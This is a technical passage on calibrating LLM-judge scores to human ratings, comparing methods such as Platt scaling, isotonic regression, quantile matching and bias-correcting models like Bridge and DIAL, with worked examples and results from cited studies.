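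Temperature scaling cannot move a probability across 50%. If a judge is 95% sure of every verdict and people agree with only 40% of them, even an infinite temperature only lowers the probability to 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this failure when small models state their confidence in their own answers. In 8 of 22 combinations of model and task, the best temperature was at the limit of the search range. For Gemma3-1B on a set of science questions, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. Platt scaling does better because the constant b in its formula can lower every probability at once. It is therefore the safer default for a judge that may be confidently wrong.

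When a judge outputs probabilities, Platt scaling should take their log-odds as its input. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out that if p itself is the input, no choice of a and b yields q = p, so the map distorts probabilities that were already right. With log-odds as the input, setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves those probabilities unchanged.

Beta calibration fits separate slopes to ln p and ln(1 − p), so the correction can differ near 0 and near 1. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) applied it, with a penalty on large parameters, to the combined verdicts of several judges. Beta calibration had a lower log loss than Platt scaling on one benchmark (0.006 against 0.022) but a higher one on another (0.016 against 0.012). The paper recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce.

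### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the map g that minimises the squared error, Σ(h − g(j))², among all maps that never decrease as the judge's score j increases. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve.

The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with the average human score at each judge score. Wherever a higher judge score has a lower human average than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives both their joint average. It repeats this until the averages never fall as the judge score rises. In the ten pairs, the human averages are 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 for judge scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. These already rise, so the algorithm uses them unchanged as the map. If three responses the judge graded 3 had a human average of 2.4 and three it graded 4 had a human average of 2.1, both grades would map to 2.25.

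Each corrected score is an average of human scores, so the corrected scores have exactly the same mean as the human labels they came from. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on this property to estimate a system's average quality.

But averages are less spread out than the scores they come from. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judges graded diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic map for each judge and criterion, mostly to 300 panel scores of model diagnoses. The maps removed the average gap but also squeezed the scores together, because every score rose while the maximum stayed at 5.

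Merging groups also removes distinctions between the judge's confidence levels. In *Provable Limits*, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept every level distinct. After isotonic regression, a team that sends its least certain verdicts to a person would have few thresholds to choose from.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the threshold of 2,000 cases using classifiers with finely graded scores, which let isotonic regression fit many small steps to noise. A judge with five grades allows at most five steps, so it should need far fewer labels. The map's accuracy then depends on the number of labels at each grade. If human scores within a grade have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of their average is 0.16 with 25 labels but 0.57 with two.

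Correction can worsen the scores of a judge that already agreed closely with people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) fitted isotonic maps to the rates at which four models assigned emotions to 2,000 texts. For three of the models, the corrected rates were closer to the human rates on 62% to 64% of texts. The correction moved Qwen3-8B's rates, which were already balanced, slightly further from the human rates.

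### Quantile matching

Quantile matching gives each judge score the human score that has the same rank in its own distribution:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are j or lower. F_H⁻¹(u) is the lowest human score h for which at least a share u of the human scores are h or lower. In the ten pairs, half of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and half of the human scores are 2 or lower, so a 3 becomes a 2. In the same way, 2 becomes 1, 4 becomes 3 and 5 becomes 4.

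Kolen describes this method under its older name, equipercentile equating, and illustrates it with two versions of a 40-question maths test taken by over 3,000 students. A 20 on the new version corresponded to about 17 on the old one, and a 25 to about 23. The method can follow a curved relationship between the scores, but it typically needs more data than a straight line does because it has to estimate two whole distributions. Smoothing the distributions reduces the noise, and *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) notes that with enough smoothing the method becomes a straight-line map.

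| Map for the ten pairs | 2, 3, 4 and 5 become | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Least-squares line | 1.4, 2.1, 2.9, 3.6 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Quantile matching | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Isotonic regression and quantile matching have the same absolute error, but isotonic regression has the lower squared error because it pulls scores towards the middle. The person gave a 3 and a 4 to the two responses that the judge graded 5. Isotonic regression corrects both scores to 3.5, missing each by half a point, while quantile matching corrects both to 4, which is right for one response and a full point off for the other. However, isotonic regression gives no response a 4, although the person gave two 4s. A team can use isotonic regression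 to report average quality, but should prefer quantile matching to report the share of responses above a pass mark, or match the mean and standard deviation if it has few labels.

Quantile matching ignores which human score belongs to which response, so the human and judge scores can come from different random samples of the same responses, just as exam boards can give two versions of a test to two equivalent groups. But the map looks just as good when the judge's scores are unrelated to the human scores. If the person's ten scores were randomly shuffled among the responses, quantile matching would still give j − 1 and an earth mover's distance of 0. Its absolute error would average 1.14, worse than the 0.9 from giving every response a 2.5. With enough labels, isotonic regression would flatten towards 2.5, showing that the judge's scores don't predict the person's.

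The method also works poorly when a judge gives the same high score to many responses, because no score map can separate responses that the judge scored the same. Suppose the judge gives 60% of responses a 5 and the rest a 4, while people give 40% a 3, 40% a 4 and 20% a 5. The formula turns 4 into 3 but leaves 5 as 5, since it always maps the highest judge score to the highest human score. The average falls from 4.6 to 4.2, still well above the human average of 3.8.

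### A comparison of 17 corrections

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 corrections on five English datasets with five-point ratings: SummEval; HelpSteer2, which contains assistant responses rated on five qualities; FLASK, which tests named skills; UPHELD, which contains multi-turn conversations; and BiGGen Bench, which covers nine capabilities with a separate rubric for each item. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B, and the study collected 62,621 judge scores. Some corrections fitted the map to all the labels at once, while others updated it after each label or small batch.

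On held-out data, 14 of the 17 methods significantly beat the raw judge. The table shows median results for eight of them. The first row follows from the percentage improvements the study reports.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching, updated after each label | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching on the judge's full score distribution | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
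| Average of the anchors with the nearest judge scores | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Dawid–Skene, which models how often each grade is confused with another | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Least-squares line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling, adapted to graded scores | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |
| Median scaling | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |

Most of these methods have similar absolute error but differ more in how well they preserve the spread of human scores. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling increased the earth mover's distance. In the ten-pair example, isotonic regression reduced it sharply because the judge scored a full point too high. The judges' scores in this study started much closer to human scores, so pulling them towards the middle could increase the distance more than correcting the average reduced it. Median scaling did badly because it stretches or compresses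 scores around the judge's median without moving the median, so it can't correct a judge that scores too high throughout.

Subasic and colleagues rank their version of quantile matching first overall on three measures, one of which is earth mover's distance. It leads on that measure partly by design, because quantile matching minimises the distance exactly on a scale with no ties. On absolute error and exact matches, it came close to the best methods but did not beat them.

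The paper's text and tables also disagree. The conclusion mentions 15 methods, but the tables list 17. According to the text, quantile matching finished first in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure, but in the results table it finished first in only 7. Dawid–Skene is sixth in the text and second in the table. Platt scaling never finished last according to the text, but in the table it did so five times, more often than any other method. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. There is stronger evidence that most corrections helped and that quantile matching kept the spread of scores without losing much accuracy on single items.

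### How many labels a score map needs

Subasic and colleagues found that increasing the labels from 10% to 100% of the available pool cut the mean absolute error of batch methods, which fit all the labels at once, by only 4.3%. For SummEval, 10% of the pool is roughly 110 summaries per criterion. A map with a few parameters changes little after relatively few labels, and most of the remaining error comes from rater noise and from responses that the judge puts in the wrong order. More labels for the same map cannot fix either problem. Methods that updated the map as labels arrived typically matched the batch methods' error after seeing 23% to 34% of the pool.

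A team that labels responses one by one also has to decide when to stop. Subasic and colleagues compared five adaptive rules, designed to stop when the error had levelled off, with stopping after a fixed 100 or 200 labels. Both fixed rules did better at the median than every adaptive rule. Stopping at 200 gave a median error about 5% to 6% above the best point in the same run, and about equal to the error after using the whole pool. Stopping at 100 gave an error about 9% above the best point and 2% above the final one. Every adaptive rule also failed badly on occasion, in the worst cases with errors more than 12 times the best.

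One or two hundred randomly sampled labels per criterion are therefore a reasonable number for fitting a single score map, and Züfle and colleagues' results suggest that a straight line can be fitted with fewer. The team will need more labels if it wants separate maps for several criteria or kinds of response.

### Cheaper judges and mixed tasks

A score map can also make a cheap judge more competitive. Averaged over all the methods, calibration closed 84% of the gap in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, and 70% of the gap between Qwen3-30B and GPT-5. When the two judges were compared with Kimi K3 instead, it closed 69% and 64% of the gap. Subasic and colleagues also tested four judges with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For three of them, calibration closed 35% to 46% of the gap. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-2b, the gap to GPT-5 grew from 0.08 to 0.20 points, perhaps partly because up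 to 20% of its outputs didn't yield a usable score.

A score map corrects the scale of a judge's scores but not their order, so a calibrated GPT-OSS-20b may estimate average scores well and still pick the best of several responses less reliably than GPT-5.

Subasic and colleagues set a target within 5% of 0.65, the average absolute error of the all-at-once methods. On four of the five datasets, most methods reached the target with the first quarter of the labels, but none reached it on BiGGen Bench, however many labels they used. The researchers plausibly attribute this to the benchmark's separate rubrics. Suppose a judge's score of 4 corresponds to a human score of 3 under one rubric and 5 under another. A single map must give both responses the same corrected score, and if that score is 4, it is off by one point in both cases, just as the raw score was.

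Separate maps solve this when a few rubrics each cover many responses, but not when each item has its own rubric, because there are then too few labels to fit each map. Moving a map to a task it was not fitted on is also risky, because a grade may mean something else there.

### Recognising a wrong order before fitting

If a judge scores one response above another but people prefer the lower-scored one, a map that never reverses the order of scores can at best make the two equal. In the earlier five-response example, judge B swapped neighbouring responses. Quantile matching would leave its scores unchanged, while isotonic regression would turn its 1 and 3 into 2s and its 7 and 9 into 8s. That halves the absolute error, from 1.6 to 0.8, but the judge can no longer separate the best response from the second best. The unchanged median Spearman correlation of 0.494 in the study by Subasic and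 colleagues reflects the same limit.

Before fitting a map, a team can check for this problem by listing the average human score and the number of labels at each judge score. If the averages rise steadily, a score map can help. If they are flat, the judge's score contains little information about human judgment. If they fall at some point by more than chance would explain, the assumption behind both Platt scaling and isotonic regression fails, as *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) warns. It is then better to find out why people dislike responses that the judge rates well than to use a map that follows the dip, even though such a map would fit the anchors.

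The average variance of the human scores within each judge grade is the lowest mean squared error that any score map can reach on those responses. In the ten pairs, the human scores have a total variance of 1.05 and an average variance within grades of 0.5, so the best map leaves 48% of the variance unexplained. A straight line leaves 1 − r² unexplained, which is 49% for these pairs.

Whether that comes from the judge depends on rater noise, which the team can estimate from responses with repeated labels. If a single rater's noise has a variance of 0.45, the judge's score captures nearly everything that a one-variable correction could predict. If the variance is 0.1, the score misses real differences in quality.

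Comparing how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other gives similar information. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for five judges and three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. For task quality, which had checkable requirements, the average correlation was 0.42 between a judge and a person and 0.47 between two people. The judges' scores had only 69% of the spread of the human scores. Here the judges ranked answers nearly as well as a person did, and rescaling could correct much of the remaining error.

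For linguistic acceptability, the correlation was 0.21 between a judge and a person but 0.36 between two people. Rescaling would spread the judges' scores over a wider range without bringing their ranking any closer to people's. The judges also correlated at 0.36 with each other, so a team that looked only at agreement between judges would have missed the problem.

A good match between the distributions of judge scores and human ratings can be misleading. Züfle and colleagues tested conversation judges whose scores had Spearman correlations of 0.09 to 0.32 with human ratings. When the judges scored conversations separately, they identified the more successful of two in 52% to 66% of cases, while always choosing the longer transcript was right in 61%. Calibration brought the distribution of their scores much closer to the human one but did not change how often they identified the more successful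 conversation.

When the judge ranks responses in the wrong order, the next step is to compare responses that received the same judge score but different human scores. If people consistently rate the longer ones lower, for example, length contains information that the judge's score lacks, and a correction that uses both length and the judge's score can change the order.

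## Modelling position, length and other known biases

The usual statistical approach to known biases assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, and that the judge's verdict also depends on measurable features such as an answer's length or its position in the prompt. Each feature gets a coefficient, and subtracting the features' contributions from the judge's score gives a corrected score.

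### The Bridge model

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a model of this kind called Bridge. It gives each response a latent score Z_H, a number that nobody observes but that determines how likely people are to give each grade. The judge has a latent score of its own:

Z_J = βZ_H + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

The x's are the measured features, or covariates. Each γ is how much one unit of a feature shifts the judge's score relative to people's scores, and β stretches or compresses the scale.

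An ordinal link turns a latent score Z into a probability for each grade. Cutoffs divide the latent scale into one interval per grade, and the chance of a grade below a cutoff is 1 / (1 + e^(−(cutoff − Z))). With three grades and cutoffs at −1 and 1, a response with a latent score of 0.5 has an 18% chance of the lowest grade, 44% of the middle one and 38% of the highest. People and the judge have separate cutoffs, so a lenient judge has lower cutoffs. For pairwise comparisons, the three grades become "A wins", "tie" and "B wins", and the latent score is B's lead over A.

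Fitting the model takes three steps:

1. Find the judge's probability for each grade. Some hosted models expose these probabilities directly. If the judge reasons before it answers, Maia Polo and colleagues sample 50 verdicts and count how often each grade appears.
2. Find the judge's cutoffs, and a latent score Z_J for each item, that reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible.
3. Choose the human cutoffs, β and the γ's that make the human labels most likely, given Z_J and the features.

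The corrected score is (Z_J − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β. If β is 1 and the coefficient for length is −0.4 per standard deviation, the judge underrates long answers relative to people, and the correction adds 0.8 to the score of an answer two standard deviations longer than average. With a pass-or-fail judge and no features, Bridge reduces to Platt scaling on the judge's log-odds.

### What Bridge gains from few labels

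Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels, on 2,780 rated responses from BiGGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They averaged the results over six judges, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. Bridge and plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities both beat the raw probabilities on log loss, calibration error and accuracy. Bridge never did worse than logistic regression and did clearly better on BiGGen Bench. One likely reason is that Bridge fits only five numbers on a five-grade scale (four cutoffs and β), while ordinary multinomial logistic regression fits 24. Putting up to 80 labelled examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt, rather than fitting a model to them, helped only slightly.

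However, this test left out the features, so it shows the value of correcting the scale rather than of modelling known biases. In a separate test, adding features improved log loss on both datasets, but the version without them already achieved most of the improvement over the raw judge.

Estimating feature coefficients also takes more labels. With a tenth of the data, at most 278 ratings or 500 comparisons, Bridge detected only 14% of the effects that were significant in the full BiGGen Bench data and 8% of those in Chatbot Arena. With half the data, it detected 60% and 46%. A team with a few hundred labels should therefore choose one or two features in advance instead of searching through dozens.

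Individual coefficients can also be misleading. When Maia Polo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to mark down responses with headers, the header coefficient fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the coefficient for lists fell much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The judge may have treated lists as a kind of header, or the two may often appear together.

### What swapping the order removes

Position bias is easier to isolate because a team can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Suppose 67% of people choose answer A over answer B, a preference of 0.7 in log-odds. The judge adds 0.5 to B because it is longer, and 0.4 to whichever answer comes first.

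| | Judge's log-odds for A | Chance that the judge picks A |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 65% |
| B first | 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 45% |
| Average log-odds | 0.2 | 55% |

The position bias is 0.4, half the difference between the first two rows, and averaging the rows removes it. The length bonus is the same in both orders, so averaging does not remove it, and the judge favours A by only 0.2 instead of 0.7.

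Averaging log-odds works better than averaging probabilities. The choice hardly matters here, since the average probability is also about 55%, but some judges have much larger biases. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that DeepSeek-chat has a bias of 2.4 log-odds towards the second answer. If a judge with that bias would otherwise favour A by 1 log-odds, the correct probability is 73%, but averaging the probabilities from the two answer orders gives 58%. Averaging probabilities always gives a result too close to 50%, although it never changes which answer is ahead.

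Many judges return only a verdict. If this judge always returned its more likely choice, it would pick A when A came first and B when B came first. A rule that requires a win in both orders would call this a tie and discard A's lead of 0.2. Fitting a model to many pairs can recover small leads like this, because it estimates the judge's position bias from all the pairs together.

### DIAL: many judge comparisons, few human ones

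Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use such a model to rank items from many judge comparisons and a few human ones. In their tests on real data, the items are whole chatbots, not individual answers. For each judge, the log-odds that it prefers item i to item j are

s_i − s_j + b if i comes first, and s_i − s_j − b if j comes first,

where s is the judge's score for an item and b is its position bias. Both orders of every pair are not needed to estimate b. Suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, each time with the first-named item shown first. The three leads cancel, because (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. The three log-odds therefore add up to 3b, which is 1.2 if b is 0.4.

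DIAL then combines the judges' corrected scores into a consensus μ. Its main version assumes that the human scores are a multiple of this consensus, s_H = cμ, so the human labels only need to determine c. DIAL fits all the parameters together by minimising the loss on the human comparisons plus λ times the loss on the judges' comparisons. A large λ keeps the judges' consensus nearly fixed, while a small one lets the human labels change it. DIAL picks the λ that best predicts each human comparison from the others, using an approximation that avoids refitting the model each time.

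"Adaptive" in the paper's title refers to this choice of λ, not to choosing which human comparisons to buy. The experiments used human labels from existing datasets, and Cai and colleagues leave cost-aware selection to future work. Under the model, though, a comparison gives more information about c when the two chatbots' consensus scores are very different, unless the result is nearly certain in advance. Comparing chatbots with equal scores gives no information about c, but a team should still collect some of these comparisons because they can reveal that the consensus is wrong.

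Cai and colleagues also derive the expected excess loss for N items and n human comparisons. It is about (N − 1) / (2n) when the ranking uses human labels alone, and 1 / (2n) when it uses the consensus. For 20 chatbots and 200 comparisons, the losses are 0.0475 and 0.0025. Human labels alone would need 19 times as many comparisons to match the consensus.

That figure holds if people's scores match the consensus exactly, apart from scale. If the mismatch adds a fixed loss of 0.01, the advantage disappears at about 900 labels, where both methods have an excess loss of about 0.0106. A smaller λ can then help by giving the human labels more influence.

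In simulations with ten items and at most 200 human comparisons, keeping the consensus fixed cut the excess loss by a factor of 8 to 14 and raised Kendall's tau from 0.75 to 0.98. The simulated people agreed exactly with the consensus, so these are best-case results.

The measured gains on Chatbot Arena, with 20 chatbots and 21 judges, were smaller. With fewer than 800 human labels, DIAL still ranked the chatbots well, but the human-only model sometimes had no finite solution, which happens, for example, when a chatbot wins or loses all its comparisons. With 800 or more labels, a simpler method that adjusts the judges' consensus to fit a human ranking beat the human-only model by 0.017 to 0.056 in Kendall's tau. DIAL did about as well as that method, which was measurably better only at 3,200 labels. DIAL is therefore most useful when there are too few human comparisons to support a ranking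 on their own.

A consensus fitted to all prompts can also fail on a subset of them. On non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected it in every data split where the test could be run, but never rejected a consensus refitted to non-English prompts alone.

### Why judge data cannot separate length from quality

Swapping two answers changes their positions but not their lengths. In the example above, the judge favours A by 0.2 after the position correction, and three explanations predict the same verdicts: A may be better by 0.2 and the judge may ignore length, A may be better by 0.7 and the judge may give B a length bonus of 0.5, or B may be better by 0.3 and the judge may penalise its length by 0.5.

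Xu and colleagues prove that this holds however many answers the judge compares. If every answer has its own unknown quality θ and a fixed length x, the judge's verdicts depend only on θ + cx, where c is the length coefficient. Adding δx to every quality and subtracting δ from c therefore leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from four judges. When they changed the length coefficient by up to 1 in either direction and refitted the qualities, the fit stayed exactly as good. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change this result.

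Software may still report a length coefficient, because fitting usually includes a penalty that favours small parameter values. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that quality is unrelated to length, so the model attributes any link between length and apparent quality to bias.

Xu and colleagues tested judges on sets of 30 factual answers. They padded some answers, regardless of accuracy, with clauses that sounded authoritative but added no information. Correcting for the padding raised the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 50% to 82%. Across five biased judges, voting over both answer orders identified 61% of the best answers, no more than making no correction. GPT-5.1 and several other strong judges identified all five without correction, although the study tested each of them on at most three sets.

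The same method reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43% on SummEval, where longer summaries tend to get higher human scores. In simulations, the correction made results worse once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

### Human labels and designs that resolve it

Human labels on the judged answers resolve the ambiguity by providing a separate measure of quality. Xu and colleagues used them with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs with human preferences. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choices from the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting. In one subset, designed to make the worse answer look attractive, agreement with people rose from 58% to 86%. In a subset of ordinary pairs, it barely changed, from 94% to 93%. The anchor set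 needs both long and short answers that the judge scored alike, because otherwise the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the score.

Another solution is to have the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. If the two versions are equally good, the judge's preference, averaged over both presentation orders, directly measures its length bias. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this design made it possible to estimate the length coefficient on every set of verdicts.

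The design measures the judge's preference for length, not how far that preference differs from people's, because people may not find the two versions equally good. To calibrate the judge against people, a team also needs human comparisons of some of the same short and long versions.

A team with very few labels can use them just to decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues propose applying it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labelled pairs, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in tests on 60 sets of answers, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. The rule is cautious, and allowed helpful corrections only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40. Xu and colleagues also allow a stronger judge to supply the labels, but the rule would then test agreement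 with that judge rather than with people.

### When people also prefer longer answers

Correcting for length can make a judge agree less with people when they also prefer longer answers. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers by 0.8 log-odds and the judge prefers it by 0.5. Removing the judge's preference for length would widen the gap from 0.3 to 0.8, while adding 0.3 in favour of the longer answer would close it. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore argue that corrections should be relative to human preferences.

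Compared with people, all six judges favoured shorter responses on both datasets. The length coefficients ranged from −0.39 to −0.83 on BiGGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also favoured bold text more than people did, with coefficients from 0.25 to 0.77.

These results are compatible with other findings that judges favour long answers, because Bridge compares the judge's preference with people's, while Xu and colleagues measured the judge's preference alone. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, yet Bridge gives the same model a negative length coefficient on both datasets.

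Bridge may also exaggerate the difference. The model assumes that the judge's latent score depends only on human preference and the listed features, but real judges also make other errors. If people tend to prefer longer answers, length then helps predict their labels even when the judge gives length the same weight they do, because it makes up for some of the noise in the judge's score. In Bridge, this would appear as a judge bias against length. The correction can still improve predictions, but the coefficient alone doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Maia Polo and colleagues describe their coefficients as associations rather than causal effects.

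A simple check for length bias is to compare how often the judge and people choose the longer answer. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose it 55% of the time and people 56%, so there was little bias to correct. On the misleading subset, GPT-4o-mini chose it 40% of the time and people 13%.

If a team decides that its raters are wrong to reward length, for example because padding makes medical advice harder to follow, it should change the rating instructions and collect new labels.

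## Training a small model on the judge's output

A program can measure an answer's length or position, but it can't easily determine whether the answer is accurate or addresses the question. The judge already assesses such qualities, and it may score several of them separately or explain its score in writing. A calibration head is a small model that learns from human labels how much weight to give each part of this output, while the judge stays frozen.

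Suppose a judge grades two answers for accuracy and style, then averages each answer's two grades into an overall score. The people who labelled the anchor set care more about accuracy, so the head learns weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for style.

| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Judge's overall score | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The head puts P first, while the judge put Q first. A score map that keeps higher scores higher could not do this.

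A small model trained on the judge's output still depends on what the judge reports. If the judge gives a true answer and a false one the same accuracy grade and describes them in the same way, the model can't tell them apart, whatever its weights.

### Four heads that use the judge's explanation

In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) fit heads to the judge's written explanation as well as its score. They first turn the explanation into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers taken from the judge's final layer. Texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, so a weighted sum of these numbers can indicate, for example, whether the explanation mentions a factual error.

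The table shows their four heads, where e is the embedding, w is a list of weights for e, v is the weight on the judge's own verdict, and c is a constant.

| Head | What the judge provides | What the head computes |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | An explanation and a score b for one response | The predicted human score, w·e + vb + c |
| Multinomial | An explanation and a probability p for each grade | A probability for each grade, proportional to exp(w·e + v ln p + c), with separate weights for each grade |
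| Bradley–Terry | An explanation comparing two responses, and a probability p that the first is better | The log-odds that people prefer the first, w·e + v ln(p / (1 − p)) + c |
| Two-headed Bradley–Terry | Separate explanations and scores, b₁ and b₂, for the two responses | The same log-odds, w·(e₁ − e₂) + v ln(b₁ / b₂) + c |

Suppose the judge gives two responses scores of 4 and 3. In the two-headed version, the scores alone give the first response log-odds of ln(4/3) = 0.288, or a 57% chance of being preferred. If v is 1, c is 0 and the explanations contribute −0.5, the log-odds become −0.212 and the probability falls to 1 / (1 + e^0.212) = 0.447, so the explanations reverse the judge's preference.

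The judge scores the responses separately, so their order in a prompt cannot affect its scores. Only c can favour the first response, and a team can prevent this by fixing c at 0. Swapping the responses then changes 0.447 to exactly 0.553.

However, the ratio b₁ / b₂ is a questionable choice. A one-point lead adds 0.288 when the scores are 4 and 3 but 0.693 when they are 2 and 1, and the formula fails if either score is 0. Using the difference b₁ − b₂, as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model does, avoids both problems.

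If v, the weight on the judge's score, is 1 and all the other weights are 0, the head reproduces that score. Sahoo and colleagues therefore argue that a head should in principle do at least as well as the judge. But fitting thousands of weights to a few hundred labels requires a penalty on large weights, and their penalty pulls every weight towards 0, including v. When the features contain little information, the head therefore moves towards a constant prediction rather than the judge's score. A team that trusts the judge's score, or a score map fitted to it, can train the head to predict only the remaining difference from the human score. The penalty then pulls the result towards the trusted score.

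### The constant-prediction baseline

Sahoo and colleagues tested the least-squares head on two datasets with human ratings. Summarize from Feedback contains summaries rated from 1 to 7, and HelpSteer2 contains assistant responses rated on five levels. They used Prometheus-7B-v2, an open model trained for grading, and Llama-3.1-8B as judges. They trained the heads on 859 ratings of summaries or 2,030 ratings of responses and averaged the results over ten random training sets.

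| Mean squared error | Summaries, Prometheus | Summaries, Llama | HelpSteer2, Prometheus | HelpSteer2, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 6.346 | 4.697 | 2.232 | 2.188 |
| Least-squares head | 2.626 | 2.700 | 1.431 | 1.366 |
| Always predicting the average human score | 2.871 | 2.871 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The head cut the Prometheus judge's error on summaries by more than half, from 6.346 to 2.626. But always predicting the average score of 4.98 would give an error of 2.871, the variance of the human test scores. This would achieve 93% of the head's reduction. The head therefore explains only 1 − 2.626 / 2.871 = 8.5% of the variation in human scores. Its best result is 12%, with Llama on HelpSteer2.

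The multinomial head is meant to match human scores exactly, but here too, always giving the same score does about as well or better. With Prometheus, the head raised the share of exact matches on summaries from 16.8% to 22.9%. People gave 24.7% of the test summaries a 7, so always answering 7 would have done better. On HelpSteer2, the head matched 41.6% of the scores with Prometheus and 41.9% with Llama, while always giving the top score would match 41.6%. The Llama version's predictions had a correlation of only 0.02 with the human scores.

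Sahoo and colleagues also report that their best heads beat the judges when trained on as few as 86 rated summaries. Predicting the average of those 86 ratings for every summary would probably have beaten the judges on squared error too.

A constant can't rank responses, so rank correlation is a better test of what the explanations add. On HelpSteer2, the least-squares head raised Spearman's rho from 0.152 to 0.244 with Prometheus and from 0.186 to 0.243 with Llama. On summaries, it lowered rho from 0.315 to 0.292 with Prometheus and from 0.212 to 0.176 with Llama.

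### Preference results on model-made labels

Sahoo and colleagues tested the two preference heads on two datasets without human preference labels. In Nectar, GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. Offset Bias is a synthetic dataset that pairs a good response with a fluent one containing a serious error. The figures below show how often each method picked the response the dataset lists as better.

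| Accuracy | Offset Bias, Prometheus | Offset Bias, Llama | Nectar, Prometheus | Nectar, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores each response separately | 64.8% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Judge compares the two | 53.5% | 53.1% | 70.7% | 71.0% |
| Bradley–Terry head | 60.5% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 69.4% |
| Two-headed Bradley–Terry head | 78.3% | 80.0% | 71.1% | 63.5% |

The two-headed version did very well on Offset Bias, where an 8-billion-parameter judge with a head nearly matched a 70-billion-parameter judge scoring responses separately (80.2%). This may be because the judge mentions the planted errors in its explanations but doesn't lower its scores enough for them. The errors also follow a few patterns, which makes them easier to learn than ordinary human preferences. On Nectar, the heads did only slightly better than the judge's own comparisons, or did worse.

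The gain on Offset Bias comes largely from the explanations. In single runs, randomly discarding 87.5% of the numbers in the embedding cut the accuracy of the two-headed Llama version from 83.5% to 58.7%. That is below the 61.5% from the judge's scores alone, so adding a head with poor features can reduce accuracy.

A team using a hosted judge cannot read the judge's final layer, but it can embed the explanation with a separate model. A small public model that produces 384-dimensional embeddings gave results similar to those from the judge's own embedding on ratings and somewhat worse on preferences. Computing the judge's own embedding took about a quarter as long as generating the explanation.

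All these figures come from the 2025 version of the paper, which claimed that the heads could outperform both fine-tuning and a judge ten times larger. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026), the version published in the journal TMLR, claims only that the heads are competitive with both. It still reports consistent gains over the original judges, but specifies that these are on the measures the heads optimise.

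### From nine questions to one call

The judge's written explanation may leave out qualities that people care about. A rubric with a separate question for each quality makes the judge address all of them, and gives the small model a handful of features instead of thousands.

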